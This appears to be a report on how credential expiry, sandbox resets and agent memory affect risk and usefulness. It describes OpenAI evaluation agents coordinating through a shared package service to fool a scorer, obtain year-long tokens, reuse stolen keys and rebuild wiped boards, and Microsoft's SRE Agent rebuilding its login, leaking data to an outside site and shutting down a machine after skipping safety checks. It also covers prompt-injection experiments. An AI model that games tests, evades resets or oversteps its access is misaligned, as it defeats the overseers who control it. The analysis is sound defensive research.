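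The group also achieved less than you might expect from its size. By 13 July it hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring system, and the check that so many agents were trying to get round didn't exist in OpenAI's tests. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but say it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step before going ahead. A common store lets short-lived agents accumulate material, but these agents only partly worked out how to use it well.

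### Which limits would have removed which part?

The judgements in the table are inferences from the two reports, since nobody has rerun the tests with these limits in place. They assume that the other conditions stayed the same, but agents blocked in one way might have tried another.

| Limit | What it would probably have removed | What would probably have remained |
|---|---|---|
| A separate package service for each run, destroyed with it | Both boards, the accounts and tokens on the service, and the key material that agents reused on 19 July | Notes on outside websites, and the model's tendencies |
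| A weekly rebuild of the shared service | Much of the slow build-up in May and June | The attack in July, which began five days after a rebuild |
| A separate credential for each run | Doubt about which run wrote which note, and access that continued after the run | The July board, which agents started after OpenAI had removed the shared credential |
| A short maximum life for tokens | The one-year tokens of 9 July | Access for agents able to obtain new tokens |
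| Replacing the service's signing key every few days | The reuse on 19 July of key material probably taken on 13 July | Anything agents did before the replacement |
| A 12-hour limit on every run | The long-serving coordinators, and the founder's direct handover to its successor | The board, and agents willing to take over |
| Expiry of access tokens that users had leaked | The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found in public and posted on 10 July | Recently leaked tokens, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems |
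| Withdrawing the research model | The tendencies of about 95% of the agents in the attack | Material that other models could find and use |

A weekly rebuild would have worked without anybody understanding what was going on. OpenAI's staff had two chances to recognise the board before July and didn't act on either, but a service rebuilt every seven days would still have lost its contents seven times between 12 May and 6 July. Agents took about two weeks to get from the first note to using the service for internet access, partly with the board's help, so weekly rebuilds might well have interrupted them. By July, agents were far too fast for that. The first breakthrough against Hugging Face came less than 54 hours after the main board's first message.

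Wiping a message board more often helps less than it seems to if agents keep running through the wipe. Six hours after the first message, the main board held 1,953 messages, about 3% of the number it would reach by 13 July, not counting files. Wiping it every six hours would not necessarily have kept it to 3%. Running agents keep what they have read in their working context and could have reposted the important parts, much as they were already using the board to protect their notes from container resets.

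To break the chain, engineers would therefore have to simultaneously clear the store and end every run that has read it. OpenAI came close to this on 5 and 6 July, when it wiped the service and paused some evaluations, but agents of the same model rebuilt the board from nothing. The mass shutdown on 12 July left the board in place, and later agents started using it.

Isolating the agents from one another would have done more than any of the time limits. The July board needed only the ordinary access that agents used to install packages and a service that let one agent see traces of another. If agents had been able to read approved packages but not write anything, it would hardly have mattered how long the service ran. Wijk and colleagues did find agents passing files to each other through outside websites, but those agents first needed internet access, which they got mainly through the package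 service.

The fix combined both approaches. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It then cut off the evaluation environment's access to the package service and later removed the service from the environment altogether. By 23 July it had shut down all known workloads using models from the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version it had missed.

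## How much risk does expiry remove?

Few companies will see anything like OpenAI's July incident, but most want to know how shorter lifetimes affect the three sources of accumulation risk: theft, permissions that nobody cleans up, and agents that seek more access than they need. Simple arithmetic answers much of the question for theft and leftover permissions, and experiments and incident reports add some figures. There is much less evidence about agents that seek excessive access.

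### How long does a thief have?

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, on average half of that lifetime remains. The thief has an average of 30 minutes with a one-hour credential and 45 days with a 90-day credential, which is 2,160 times as long. This assumes that nobody cancels the credential and that the thief can't renew it.

Thieves rarely steal credentials at a random moment, though. Many find them in old logs, backups or code, long after they were issued. If a thief finds a token issued at a random time in the past year, a 90-day token will still work about 25% of the time, and a one-hour token about one time in 8,800. Short lifetimes help most in this case and least against a thief who can read where the agent's harness stores its tokens, because that thief gets each new token as it arrives.

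Cutting the thief's time by a factor of 2,160 doesn't cut the harm by the same factor. What matters is whether the thief can finish. If the job takes a time c and the credential lasts for T, the chance that a theft at a random moment leaves enough time is

1 − c/T,

or zero if c is longer than T. To use this formula we need a realistic value for c, and a large theft in 2025 supplies one.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

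Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many connected Drift to the Salesforce accounts where they store customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens.

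Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the attacker used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

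One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline to the second. The attacker first logged in at 22:14 on 12 August and, on and off for several days, counted records and checked how much data one user could request. The main export began at 11:11:56 on 17 August and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

That makes c about three and a half minutes for the export alone, or about four and a half days from first login to export. The table shows the formula's result for both.

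| Credential lifetime | Average time left to the thief | Chance of finishing the export alone | Chance of finishing everything at the attacker's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 33% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 78% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 94% | 0% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | Nearly 100% | 35% |
| 90 days | 45 days | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A one-hour lifetime would have stopped this attacker at the pace they chose, but only about 6% of thieves who already knew what they wanted. I think the real protection is closer to the 6% figure, because the attacker had no reason to hurry and the bursts of requests in Cloudflare's timeline total only about six and a half minutes. A thief who stole a one-hour token at a random point in its life and ran those requests back to back would finish before it expired 89% of the time.

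People ran this attack with scripts, so it doesn't show how fast an AI agent would be. An agent probably couldn't speed up the export much, since that depends on Salesforce. But the agent could well shorten the days of looking around, which is the part that short lifetimes interrupt.

### Would expiry have stopped it?

Kolhe (2026), who works at the identity software company Okta, argues in *AI Security* that the Drift theft was a case of authorisation that outlived its purpose, because Drift's customers had granted many of the tokens months earlier. His reading doesn't fit Cloudflare, which still needed Drift to talk to visitors to its website, so any sensible renewal rule would have kept the connection.

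The thief also took refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News, so one-hour access tokens alone would have made little difference. Restricting where the tokens worked looks more promising. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses and that successful connections from anywhere else were suspect. If Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses, the attacker would have had to work from inside Drift's own systems.

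Expiry looks better when compared with revoking tokens by hand, as happened in the Drift breach. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse and three days after Cloudflare lost its data. Cloudflare and Workday, another customer, heard about the theft on 23 August.

If somebody cancels a credential a time D after the theft, and D is shorter than its lifetime T, the thief's average time falls from T/2 to

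D − D²/(2T).

If a 90-day token is stolen at a random point in its life, it stays usable for another 45 days on average. Detecting the theft and revoking the token after twelve days reduces that average to 11.2 days. Detection therefore removes most of the exposure for long-lived credentials, but it has to work every time. It hardly matters for a one-hour token, because even a good security team would usually respond after the token had expired.

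Cancelling by hand also depends on knowing what to cancel, while expiry works without a complete list of victims. Eight days after the main revocation, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens too. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves, which Salesloft couldn't cancel, so it had to ask each customer to do it.

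The stolen text could have given the attackers access to other systems, because customers paste secrets into support requests. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens, all of which it replaced. It found no sign that they had been misused. These tokens' lifetimes don't depend on those of Drift's tokens, so giving Drift shorter-lived tokens would not have disabled a permanent key in an exported support case.

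Afterwards, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party services every week. At the attacker's actual pace, a weekly change at a random time would have fallen between the first login and the export about two times in three. It would almost never help against an attacker who exported the data right after logging in.

### What if the attacker keeps coming back?

A thief who loses access may steal it again. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move. The defender might rebuild the server, for example, and the attacker might break into it. Neither player sees the other's moves. A player's score rises with time in control and falls with each move.

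The simplest version has both players moving at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender resets the server every δ₀ hours and the attacker breaks in every δ₁ hours, with δ₀ no longer than δ₁. The chance that a break-in falls between two given resets is δ₀/δ₁. When one does, it is equally likely to come at any point, so the attacker holds the server for half the interval on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

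δ₀ / (2δ₁),

which is half the ratio of the attacker's rate to the defender's. With a reset every hour and a break-in every ten hours, the attacker has control 5% of the time. If the defender resets only once a day, the attacker is now the faster player, and the same reasoning gives the attacker 79%.

Costs determine how often each side should move. If a break-in costs the attacker as much as one hour of control is worth, and the defender resets more often than every two hours, the attacker gets less than an hour of control from each break-in on average, so its best choice is to stop. When a reset costs the defender less than a break-in costs the attacker, and both sides play their best regular strategies, the attacker's share of control is half the ratio of the reset cost to the break-in cost. If a reset costs a tenth as much as a break-in, the attacker's share is again 5%.

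This is a good argument for making teardown easy. In 2013, van Dijk and colleagues expected virtual machines to help defenders because refreshing one takes much less work than reinstalling a physical computer. An agent platform that starts a new microVM for every run reduces that work further.

The 5% depends on assumptions that agents often break.

Van Dijk and colleagues show that regular resets do little good against an attacker who knows when each one happens and can move straight after it. An attacker who needs six minutes to get back in after every hourly reset controls the server for 54 minutes of each hour, or 90% of the time. With tokens, the timing is easy to learn because a thief can often read the expiry time in the token itself. Resetting at random moments makes knowledge of the last reset useless, but it is worse against an attacker who wasn't watching. Suppose such an attacker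 breaks in every ten hours. With fixed hourly resets, they keep control for an average of half an hour each time, or 5% of the time. With random resets that average one an hour, they keep it for about an hour, or 10% of the time.

Breaking in also takes time, which helps the defender. *FlipThem*, a paper that extends the game to several resources, mentions versions in which the attacker sees the resets but cannot take over instantly. If a break-in takes longer than the gap between resets and each reset sends the attacker back to the start, the attacker never gets control. Knowing how long it takes to steal the credential again helps engineers choose a lifetime. It may take only seconds if the original vulnerability is still open.

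A reset also has to remove the attacker completely. In one variant that van Dijk and colleagues describe, patching a machine doesn't dislodge an attacker who used an unknown flaw, but reinstalling the software does. Giving an agent a new sandbox is more like patching if the sandbox loads a poisoned instruction file from the repository, because the attacker's instructions come back with the file.

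Finally, the game rewards players for time in control. Van Dijk and colleagues intend it for attackers who want lasting control rather than a single objective. For someone who wants one copy of the customer table, control for 5% of the day is enough. That is 72 minutes, in which Cloudflare's export could run 21 times.

### How many unused permissions build up?

Leftover permissions are easier to count. If people and software grant agents g permissions a day and each lasts T days, the average number live at any moment is

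g × T.

The average number of live grants equals the number issued per day multiplied by their average lifetime in days. This is Little's law, a standard result about queues, and it holds whatever the pattern of arrivals. Suppose a company makes 20 grants a day. If each lasts one hour, about 0.8 are live on average. If each lasts 90 days, 1,800 are live. If they never expire, the total rises by 7,300 a year.

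Few tasks need 90 days, so most of those 1,800 permissions would be residual authority. Real companies may do about as badly. Kolhe cites OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, as reporting that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. At 20 grants a day, that would leave about 940 unneeded credentials active at any time. Kolhe doesn't explain how OWASP measured the 47 days, so the figure is only a rough guide.

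The count gives every permission equal weight, but one permission to manage user accounts can matter more than a hundred to read log files. Still, an attacker who takes over an agent with 1,800 live permissions is far more likely to find a useful one than an attacker who takes over an agent with only a few.

Renewal can undo most of the gain from expiry. If software renews a one-hour grant with probability r each time it runs out, the grant lasts 1/(1 − r) hours on average, so the number of live grants becomes g × T/(1 − r).

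| Chance of renewal each hour | Average life of the grant | Live grants at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 hour | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2 hours | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 hours | 8 |
| 99% | 100 hours | 83 |
| 99.9% | About 42 days | 833 |
| 100% | No limit | Rises by 20 a day |

If one-hour grants are renewed about 99.95% of the time, as many accumulate as with 90-day grants that nobody renews. The security team would see one-hour tokens in every log and might think the problem was solved.

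High renewal rates are easy to reach by accident. At a renewal rate of 99%, the company's 20 new grants a day lead to 1,980 renewals a day, far too many for people to consider one by one. The company has to automate the decision, and if the software checks only whether the agent asked, r is close to 100%.

A limit on total life works much better than a slightly stricter renewal test. If every grant ends after eight hours regardless of renewals, a 99% renewal rate leaves about 6.4 live grants, and even a 100% rate leaves only 6.7. The limit also ends the rare long-lived grants that an average can hide. Suppose 99 grants in 100 end when they should, but a forgotten script keeps renewing the hundredth. Without the limit, 73 of these unmonitored grants would be live after a year.

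### What do leftover approvals do to an attack?

Counting live permissions doesn't show how much harm they do. Zhang and colleagues measured part of that harm by running the same attacks on agents twice, once with no saved approvals and once with approvals built up from earlier tasks.

One study first examined what eight coding agents, mostly in versions released in August and September 2026, store when a user approves an action. Four save the approval as a rule that lets matching actions through later.

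| Coding agent | What it saves after a lasting approval |
|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool, such as the shell |
| Gemini CLI | The main command, without the rest of the line |
| Codex | The opening part of the command |
| OpenCode | The exact command, for one project |

The other four work differently. Cline and Continue keep permissions as settings, OpenHands limits an approval to one conversation, and Aider saves only refusals.

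Software can store a much broader approval than the user gave. In Gemini CLI, approving a change to one note file's access rights also approves the same command for other files. Codex keeps its rule in the user's home directory, so a rule from one project applies in the next, and the rule doesn't include the user's reason for agreeing.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how many later actions went through without a prompt because of approvals from ordinary earlier work, counting only actions that would have needed a prompt with no earlier approvals. With Goose, all of them went through after one earlier task. With Gemini CLI, the share was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

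For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an agent's data contains planted instructions to do something harmful. Software around the agent copied the approval rules of real products in their broadest form, where approving a tool once approves it permanently. It blocked any unapproved action that would change something. The researchers chose the harmless earlier tasks before testing, without checking whether the approvals from those tasks would help the attack.

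| Model | Harmful action attempted, no saved approvals | Harmful action attempted, after 64 tasks | Rise in attack success, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.3% | 47.6% | 35.1 (30.6 to 39.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 27.9 (23.6 to 32.0) |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 36.2% | 23.5 (19.5 to 27.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 15.4% | 11.4 (7.8 to 15.6) |
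| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |

The saved approvals let harmful attempts through without making the models try them more often. Zhang and colleagues split the success rate into the chance that the model attempts the action, the chance that the software allows it without asking, and the chance that it then works. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, that is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 28%. With no saved approvals, the middle term is zero, so the product is zero too.

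This also explains the bottom of the table. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in 1 of 508 cases, so there was almost nothing for expiry to prevent. All the attacks used one fixed template, so a model that resists it might not resist a better one. Even so, expiry helps people most when their model is easy to fool.

The risk rose fastest over the first few tasks. For GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time after one earlier task, 13.6% after four and 27.9% after 64. Somebody who gives an agent four tasks a day and clears its approvals every night would still face about half the 64-task rate by evening. Clearing them weekly would reduce the risk very little. To remove most of it, approvals would need to expire after about one task.

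In this experiment, narrowing the scope of approvals removed most of the extra risk without any expiry, and time limits removed the rest. When an approval covered only the exact resource the user had approved, such as one recipient or one file, GPT-4.1's figure after 64 tasks fell from 27.9% to 2.9%. For the four models that the attacks affected, the reduction was between 84% and 93%. Limiting approvals to the current task brought the figure to zero for every model, but that follows from the design of the test, because the harmful action was never part of the current task.

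The live test used Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose with their own approval systems. It covered 55 cases in which something an approved action relied on, such as the contents of a script, had changed since the approval. Each case ran five times with saved approvals and five times without. Saved approvals raised attack success by 24.9 percentage points on average. The effect was strongest in Goose, which stores the least about each approval, and weakest in Codex.

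In one Goose case, the altered script did its normal job and also created a harmless marker file. Without the saved approval, Goose asked for permission to run the script, the test software denied it, and no marker appeared. With the saved approval, Goose ran the script without asking, and the marker appeared. All five repetitions had the same result.

Neither figure estimates how often such attacks happen. Zhang and colleagues chose the 55 live cases from 133 candidates because a change of context could affect the result. The comparison also assumes that somebody refuses the harmful action when prompted. If tired users approve half of the prompts, expiry would prevent only about half of the successful attacks in the first experiment.

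### Can expiry restrain an agent that wants more access?

Expiry limits what an access-seeking agent can carry into its next run, but not what it does while its credentials work. An agent that can get the software to renew its credentials controls how long they work. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used their existing access to obtain tokens that lasted a year.

Clean-up is also less effective against an agent that tries to get around it. Suppose a run can write to 20 places outside its sandbox, such as caches, logs and shared folders, and clean-up works 99% of the time in each, with independent failures. A note that a careless agent leaves in one of them has a 1% chance of surviving. If an agent leaves a copy in all 20, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. Over ten such runs, the chance rises to 87%. Real failures aren't independent, and that makes things worse,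 because a place that nobody has thought to clean is never cleaned, and an agent looking for such places needs to find only one.

How much expiry helps here depends on how often agents try to keep access, how often they succeed, and whether they behave differently when they know the access will end. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. It found that attempts at harmful actions did not rise as permissions built up. But the harmful goal came from an attacker's planted text, and the models never saw the list of saved approvals, so they learned what they were allowed to do only when the software blocked them. An agent that knows it has an administrator's password might act differently.

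A fairer test would run the same model on the same tasks, with access it knows is temporary in some runs and lasting in others. Researchers could count requests for permissions the task doesn't need, attempts to copy credentials, and notes left for later runs. The result could go either way, because an agent has less reason to collect access that will expire, but some of OpenAI's agents took more risks as their runs neared the end.

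Expiry helps people notice misuse. An agent with 15-minute tokens has to request a new one four times an hour, and the issuer can log each request with the task meant to justify it. A request made after the task's ticket has closed is a clear warning, provided someone has set up the issuer to check ticket status.

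## What do these limits cost in usefulness?

An agent that begins every task without credentials, saved approvals or notes has more to do than one that kept them. It spends time obtaining credentials through a system that somebody had to build, interrupts people for consent, and relearns things that an earlier run had already learned. If a token or sandbox expires halfway through a job, the job may fail. Researchers have measured the relearning fairly well, but the evidence on the other problems is limited to a few figures, some arithmetic and many assurances from vendors.

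### Credentials and consent

Short-lived tokens probably add little delay. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 11.9 minutes and about 70 turns per task, or roughly ten seconds a turn. If every turn needed a new token and each exchange took a tenth of a second, which is an assumption, the agent would be about 1% slower. With 15-minute tokens, it would need one exchange per task. A chain of several agents would add this delay at every step.

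Building the system that issues the tokens takes more work. Microsoft rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, partly to keep credentials out of the sandbox. Microsoft's published account gives no figure for staff time or added delay. Vendors also offer to do this work for their customers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, a Microsoft feature that gives an agent only the authority an approved task needs, and reduces or ends that authority as the task changes. So far this is Microsoft's description of its own product.

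Tests by Zhang and colleagues give a rough measure of how many more consent prompts users would see if approvals expired, because expiry brings back the prompts that saved approvals would have suppressed. Over many tasks, saved approvals suppressed most prompts in Gemini CLI but few in Codex. Clearing approvals would therefore annoy Gemini CLI users far more than Codex users. It would also protect Gemini CLI users more, since each skipped prompt saves an interruption but lets an action run without the user checking it.

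Waiting for an approval usually takes longer than giving it. An engineer may need only ten seconds to approve a write, but if the agent asks at 18:00 and the engineer returns at 09:00, the agent waits fifteen hours. Mistral's platform ends a session after three hours of waiting for the user, so the sandbox would also be gone by then.

### Do tasks outlast their sessions?

METR's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This is only a lower bound, because METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

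The 16-hour horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and an agent may work much faster. It would have to work only twice as fast as the person to finish within eight hours, the default maximum for a session on Amazon's AgentCore. It also fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it would make sense for a company to give it shorter ones. Session limits are more likely to interrupt jobs that involve heavy computation or waiting for people.

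Tokens expire much sooner than sandboxes, and each renewal can fail. An agent that runs for 16 hours on 15-minute tokens needs 63 renewals. If each fails 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁶³, or about 47%. With one-hour tokens, it is 14%. Automatic retries would fix most of these failures if the issuer is only briefly unavailable.

### A twenty-hour job in eight-hour sandboxes

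Suppose the company asks the billing agent to recalculate two years of invoices and find every customer who paid twice. Each month of invoices takes 50 minutes, so the job takes 20 hours. The sandbox lasts only eight hours. Unless progress is saved, the job can never finish, because each new sandbox starts again at the first month.

The harness therefore saves a checkpoint outside the sandbox after the agent processes each month. The checkpoint lists the finished months, the location and fingerprint of each results file, the next month to process, and any request without a confirmed reply. It contains no tokens. Zhao and Zhao use a similar checkpoint when they move an agent to a new machine. Their protocol lets the checkpoint refer to secrets without containing them, and the new machine obtains its own credentials.

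| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 to 16:30 | The first sandbox processes months 1 to 9 |
| 16:30 to 16:45 | The harness stops new work, saves, cancels the old tokens and starts a second sandbox, which proves its identity and gets a fresh read token |
| 16:45 to 00:15 | The second sandbox processes months 10 to 18 |
| 00:15 to 00:30 | The harness repeats the switch |
| 00:30 to 05:30 | The third sandbox processes months 19 to 24 |
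| Tuesday 09:00 | The engineer reviews the list and approves a short write token for the corrections |

The two switches add 30 minutes, or 2.5%. If a sandbox crashes partway through a month, the agent repeats 25 minutes of work on average and 50 at most.

The old sandbox must not keep working alongside the new one. Zhao and Zhao prevent this with a number that increases at each handover, and software that follows the protocol rejects requests carrying an old number. An outside payment provider doesn't check that number, so the harness also has to cancel the old tokens. If a correction was sent just before the switch and no reply came back, the harness checks with the billing service whether it took effect, or can resend it if the service detects duplicates. If neither is possible, the harness should stop and ask a person.

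Zhao and Zhao tested a planned interruption under supervision. The task resumed from its checkpoint, and the system rejected a late reply from the old worker and recorded the task as complete only once. They have not shown that the system recovers automatically from every crash that leaves files half written.

Fresh credentials also let people stop the job. If the engineer closes the ticket at 23:00 and the issuer checks tickets before renewing, the agent loses access by 23:15, with sixteen months of results saved.

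### Rebuilding a team from its notes

Losing a session does more harm when several agents share the work. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, a lead agent coordinates others, called teammates, each with its own conversation. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) explains that closing the terminal stops the teammates and loses anything they knew but had not written to a file. Resuming the session restores the lead but not the teammates, and the lead may then try to message agents that no longer exist. In recent versions the task list survives, but the user still has to recreate the agents and explain the background again.

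Wang's remedy is a folder of notes for each agent, covering its role, current work, decisions and unfinished commitments. After a restart, one command creates new agents, which read their predecessors' notes. Each agent writes its notes for its successor, so they are shorter than a transcript and a person can check them. The notes are stored in the project's files, where the team can track changes. Wang reports no benchmarks or user studies, so the time saved is unknown. But the design lets a team of agents continue its work from documents after all the original agents have stopped running.

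### Do agents do better with memories of earlier runs?

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) reports one of the larger gains. In its system, one agent decides what a complete answer would contain and another collects the data. Their main task was to list every desktop graphics card NVIDIA released between 1990 and 2024, with nine details for each. The total is uncertain because it depends on whether variants count as separate products. Claude Opus 4.6 did the task six times, and after each run the agents wrote down lessons, such as which websites block automated access. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, then did it six times with Opus's notes and six times without.

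Without the notes, Sonnet averaged 93.1% coverage in 7.0 rounds for $9.40. With them, it averaged 98.6% in 4.5 rounds for $5.13. Coverage is measured against each run's own estimate of the total, so a run can score well by underestimating the total. The last three runs with notes all settled on 266 cards, which Xie treats as strong evidence. But the final run justified that figure by citing earlier notes, so the runs may agree partly because of the notes. The notes also came from a stronger model, and an agent's own notes might help it less.

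On a much harder mathematics problem, five of six runs with notes produced usable work, compared with four of six without. Among the usable runs, the average score was 89.9% with notes and 97.5% without, and only one run with notes reached 100%, compared with three without. Xie suggests that the notes helped weaker attempts that would otherwise have failed outright, but six runs are too few to tell.

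Small comparisons are unreliable because an agent's results vary from run to run. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran a coding agent twice on the same 48 tasks without changing anything, and 9 of the tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. Renor's experiment tested memory within a task by automatically reminding the agent of its last finding whenever the harness shortened its conversation. With the reminder, the agent solved four more of the first 48 tasks but five fewer of the next 50. Overall it solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without.

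Larger tests on memory carried between tasks give mixed results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used 111 tasks from 90 code repositories and kept only tasks where a lesson from earlier work had already helped a reference agent, which favours memory. When five other models received these lessons directly, four solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more of the tasks, and all five took fewer steps. None of the gains in solved tasks was statistically distinguishable from zero. When four existing memory systems had to build and find the lessons themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and system did no better than the same model without memory.

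*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 133 tasks that it usually failed, giving it memories built by a system called A-Mem from the repository's longer history. With these memories, 13.2% of attempts changed from failure to success and 6.9% from success to failure, a net gain of 6.3 points. The new failures came mainly from agents reusing an old solution without checking that it fitted the new problem, and unrelated history tended to make this worse. Giving the agent the complete records of earlier runs cut its steps from 185 to between 113 and 142, but it then had to read several times as much text.

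REM, a memory system built by Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Yale, condenses each past run into a note of about 270 tokens (a few hundred words at most). It reduced cost by 17%, but its gain in solved tasks could easily be due to chance. REM also keeps a longer record of earlier edits and shows it only when the agent fails a test. Agents that saw this record once and then lost it solved 27.6% of tasks, while those that kept it in view solved 24.9%, the same as agents with no memory.

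| Test | Model | Solved without memory | Solved with memory | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VibeMemBench*, proven lesson | Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 95% interval for the change: −0.2 to +9.5 points |
| *VibeMemBench*, Mem0 memory system | GLM-5 | 55.0% | 49.5% | 95% interval for the change: −10.6 to −0.5 points |
| *MemDev-Bench*, A-Mem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.3% | 41.6% | Three runs, on tasks the agent usually failed |
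| *REM* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.9% | 27.6% | Three runs, p = 0.22 |
| *REM* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | One run |

In the REM tests (last row), the two strongest models lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points under every kind of memory, even when the researchers supplied the right past run by hand. Chen and colleagues think the notes distracted models that would have found the fault unaided. The tests used only one run per model, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, resetting a coding agent between tasks would hurt performance less as models improve, and might even help.

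That reasoning fails for facts the agent cannot work out. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project with two interchangeable login modules, where the team had chosen one but the code didn't show which. Agents without memory called it a tie and guessed. Recording the decision in one session cut the rate of repeated mistakes in the next from 100% to 0%, for both a frontier model and a smaller one. The test had only five repetitions, but the result is unsurprising, since even a skilled agent cannot recover a decision that nobody wrote down.

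Relearning mostly takes an agent extra time and money when the answer is in the code, but when the answer is only in people's heads, the agent gets fewer answers right. A short project file can hold this unwritten knowledge, provided the harness includes the file in the agent's context. In a small test in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent connected to a memory store with four relevant notes never called it in 114 turns. Renor's agents wrote notes of their own in only 6 of 48 runs.

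### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has tried to avoid both standing credentials and constant human review. It argues that if people approve every meaningful action, they are still operating the system. But it reports four failures from its own experience, none of which involved an attacker.

| What the agent did | What allowed it | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| Its GitHub token expired during a test, so it read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it, and saved new access and refresh tokens | The harness's files were within its reach | Run the harness outside the sandbox |
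| It had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free public website that extracts text | An open network connection | Block outgoing connections by default |
| It found a customer's credential in a repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it | Secrets in tool results reached the model | Remove secrets before the model reads the results (an internal pilot) |
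| It shut down a virtual machine after three of five safety checks, because the logging service had failed and a past case looked similar | A valid permission, used through a route the approval rules didn't cover | Have separate software judge each action's risk (unfinished) |

The GitHub failure shows a drawback of expiry. When the token expired on schedule, the agent replaced it with a longer-lived refresh token. Microsoft now keeps real credentials outside the sandbox. When a program such as Git asks to log in, it receives a placeholder that works for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A credential proxy swaps the placeholder for a real, short-lived credential. Existing programs don't need to be rewritten, and the agent has no credentials to restore when a token expires.

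According to Microsoft's *security overview* of the product, each tool call runs in a new process, and all the processes it starts end with it. The agent discards raw query results after processing them, but Microsoft's *Security Overview* on the product's own site explains that the history of tool calls, with summarised results, stays in the conversation. The agent can therefore build on what it learned an hour ago without keeping the access it used to learn it.

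Microsoft hasn't yet solved the problem of constant review, however. In production, the agent can read freely, but it needs a person's approval for every change and cannot delete anything. The risk check that would let it make routine changes alone is the least settled part of the design. The check would weigh the operation, the target and the evidence, so the agent could restart an unresponsive test machine but would have to wait for approval to shut down a critical one. Microsoft also admits to gaps it has only recently closed, including one that let the agent perform a blocked action through a different tool. The account is candid for a vendor's, but it includes no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the new design is.

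### Should knowledge last and authority expire?

Microsoft's design suggests a general rule of letting agents keep their knowledge but revoking their permissions. The rule is based on the claim that most of the usefulness of persistence comes from lasting knowledge and most of the risk from lasting permissions.

The evidence on usefulness partly supports this. Lasting authority mainly saves prompts and set-up time, and in Santos-Grueiro's ten scripted cases, withdrawing it after use didn't reduce the agent's success. Knowledge the agent can't rediscover is very useful, but memories of old coding runs help much less than their vendors suggest, and a strong model may do better without them.

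The claim about risk is weaker. Long-lived tokens did enormous damage in the Drift theft, but none of Microsoft's four failures depended on authority that had outlasted its task, and memory played a part in two of them. These four don't represent agent failures in general. Microsoft was already using short-lived credentials, so the failures that remained would tend to have other causes. They do show what kinds of failure a company should expect after adopting short-lived credentials.

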